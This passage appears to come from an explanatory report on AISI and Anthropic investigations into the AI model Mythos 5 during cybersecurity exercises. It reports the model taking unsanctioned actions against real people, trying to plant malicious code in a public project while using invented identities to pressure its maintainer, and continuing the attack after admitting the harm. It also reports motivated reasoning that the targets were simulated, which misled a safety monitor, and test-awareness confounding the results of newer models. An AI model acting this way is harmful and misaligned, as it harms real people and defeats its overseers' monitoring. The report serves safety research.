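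### A second investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It was more cautious about what the agent had believed than Anthropic had been in July, reporting a "mixed picture".

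AISI considered a simpler explanation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think that no solution existed within the task's scope. That may have encouraged the attacks but can't fully explain them, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

In the 23 October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that replaces the earlier record when a run becomes too long for the model to read in full. They added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulator for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

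After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every replay. This gap between its answers and its actions is even wider than in Anthropic's test. However, the edited summary still listed steps of the attack among the things to do next, so the model's notes contradicted each other. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

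Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 kinds clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have such files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue.

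These arguments became more common as an attack went on, and so did the claim that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to account for this. In 25 replays, a separate model judged only the results the agent had received. It found that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only 1. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the agent complete a task, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

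### Where the investigations agree

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also published on 23 October, counts unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, which matches AISI's figures. Both organisations also found that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated, and that getting it to acknowledge possible harm often didn't stop it. Neither has established what in its training caused this behaviour.

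The two accounts agree less on why newer models do better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had suggested in September that changes in training explain such improvements. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain when the models see no sign of a test. A lower attack rate in a test could therefore be another case where the output was corrected but the fault remains.

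The agreement between the two teams is also not fully independent, because they shared their findings and both used Claude models to grade results. METR, an independent evaluator, is due to review both sets of incidents. Anthropic has formally agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is sharing its transcripts.

The wrong reason an agent gives for its actions can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the research model's run, the monitor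 raised an alert only because the model had written about the harm.
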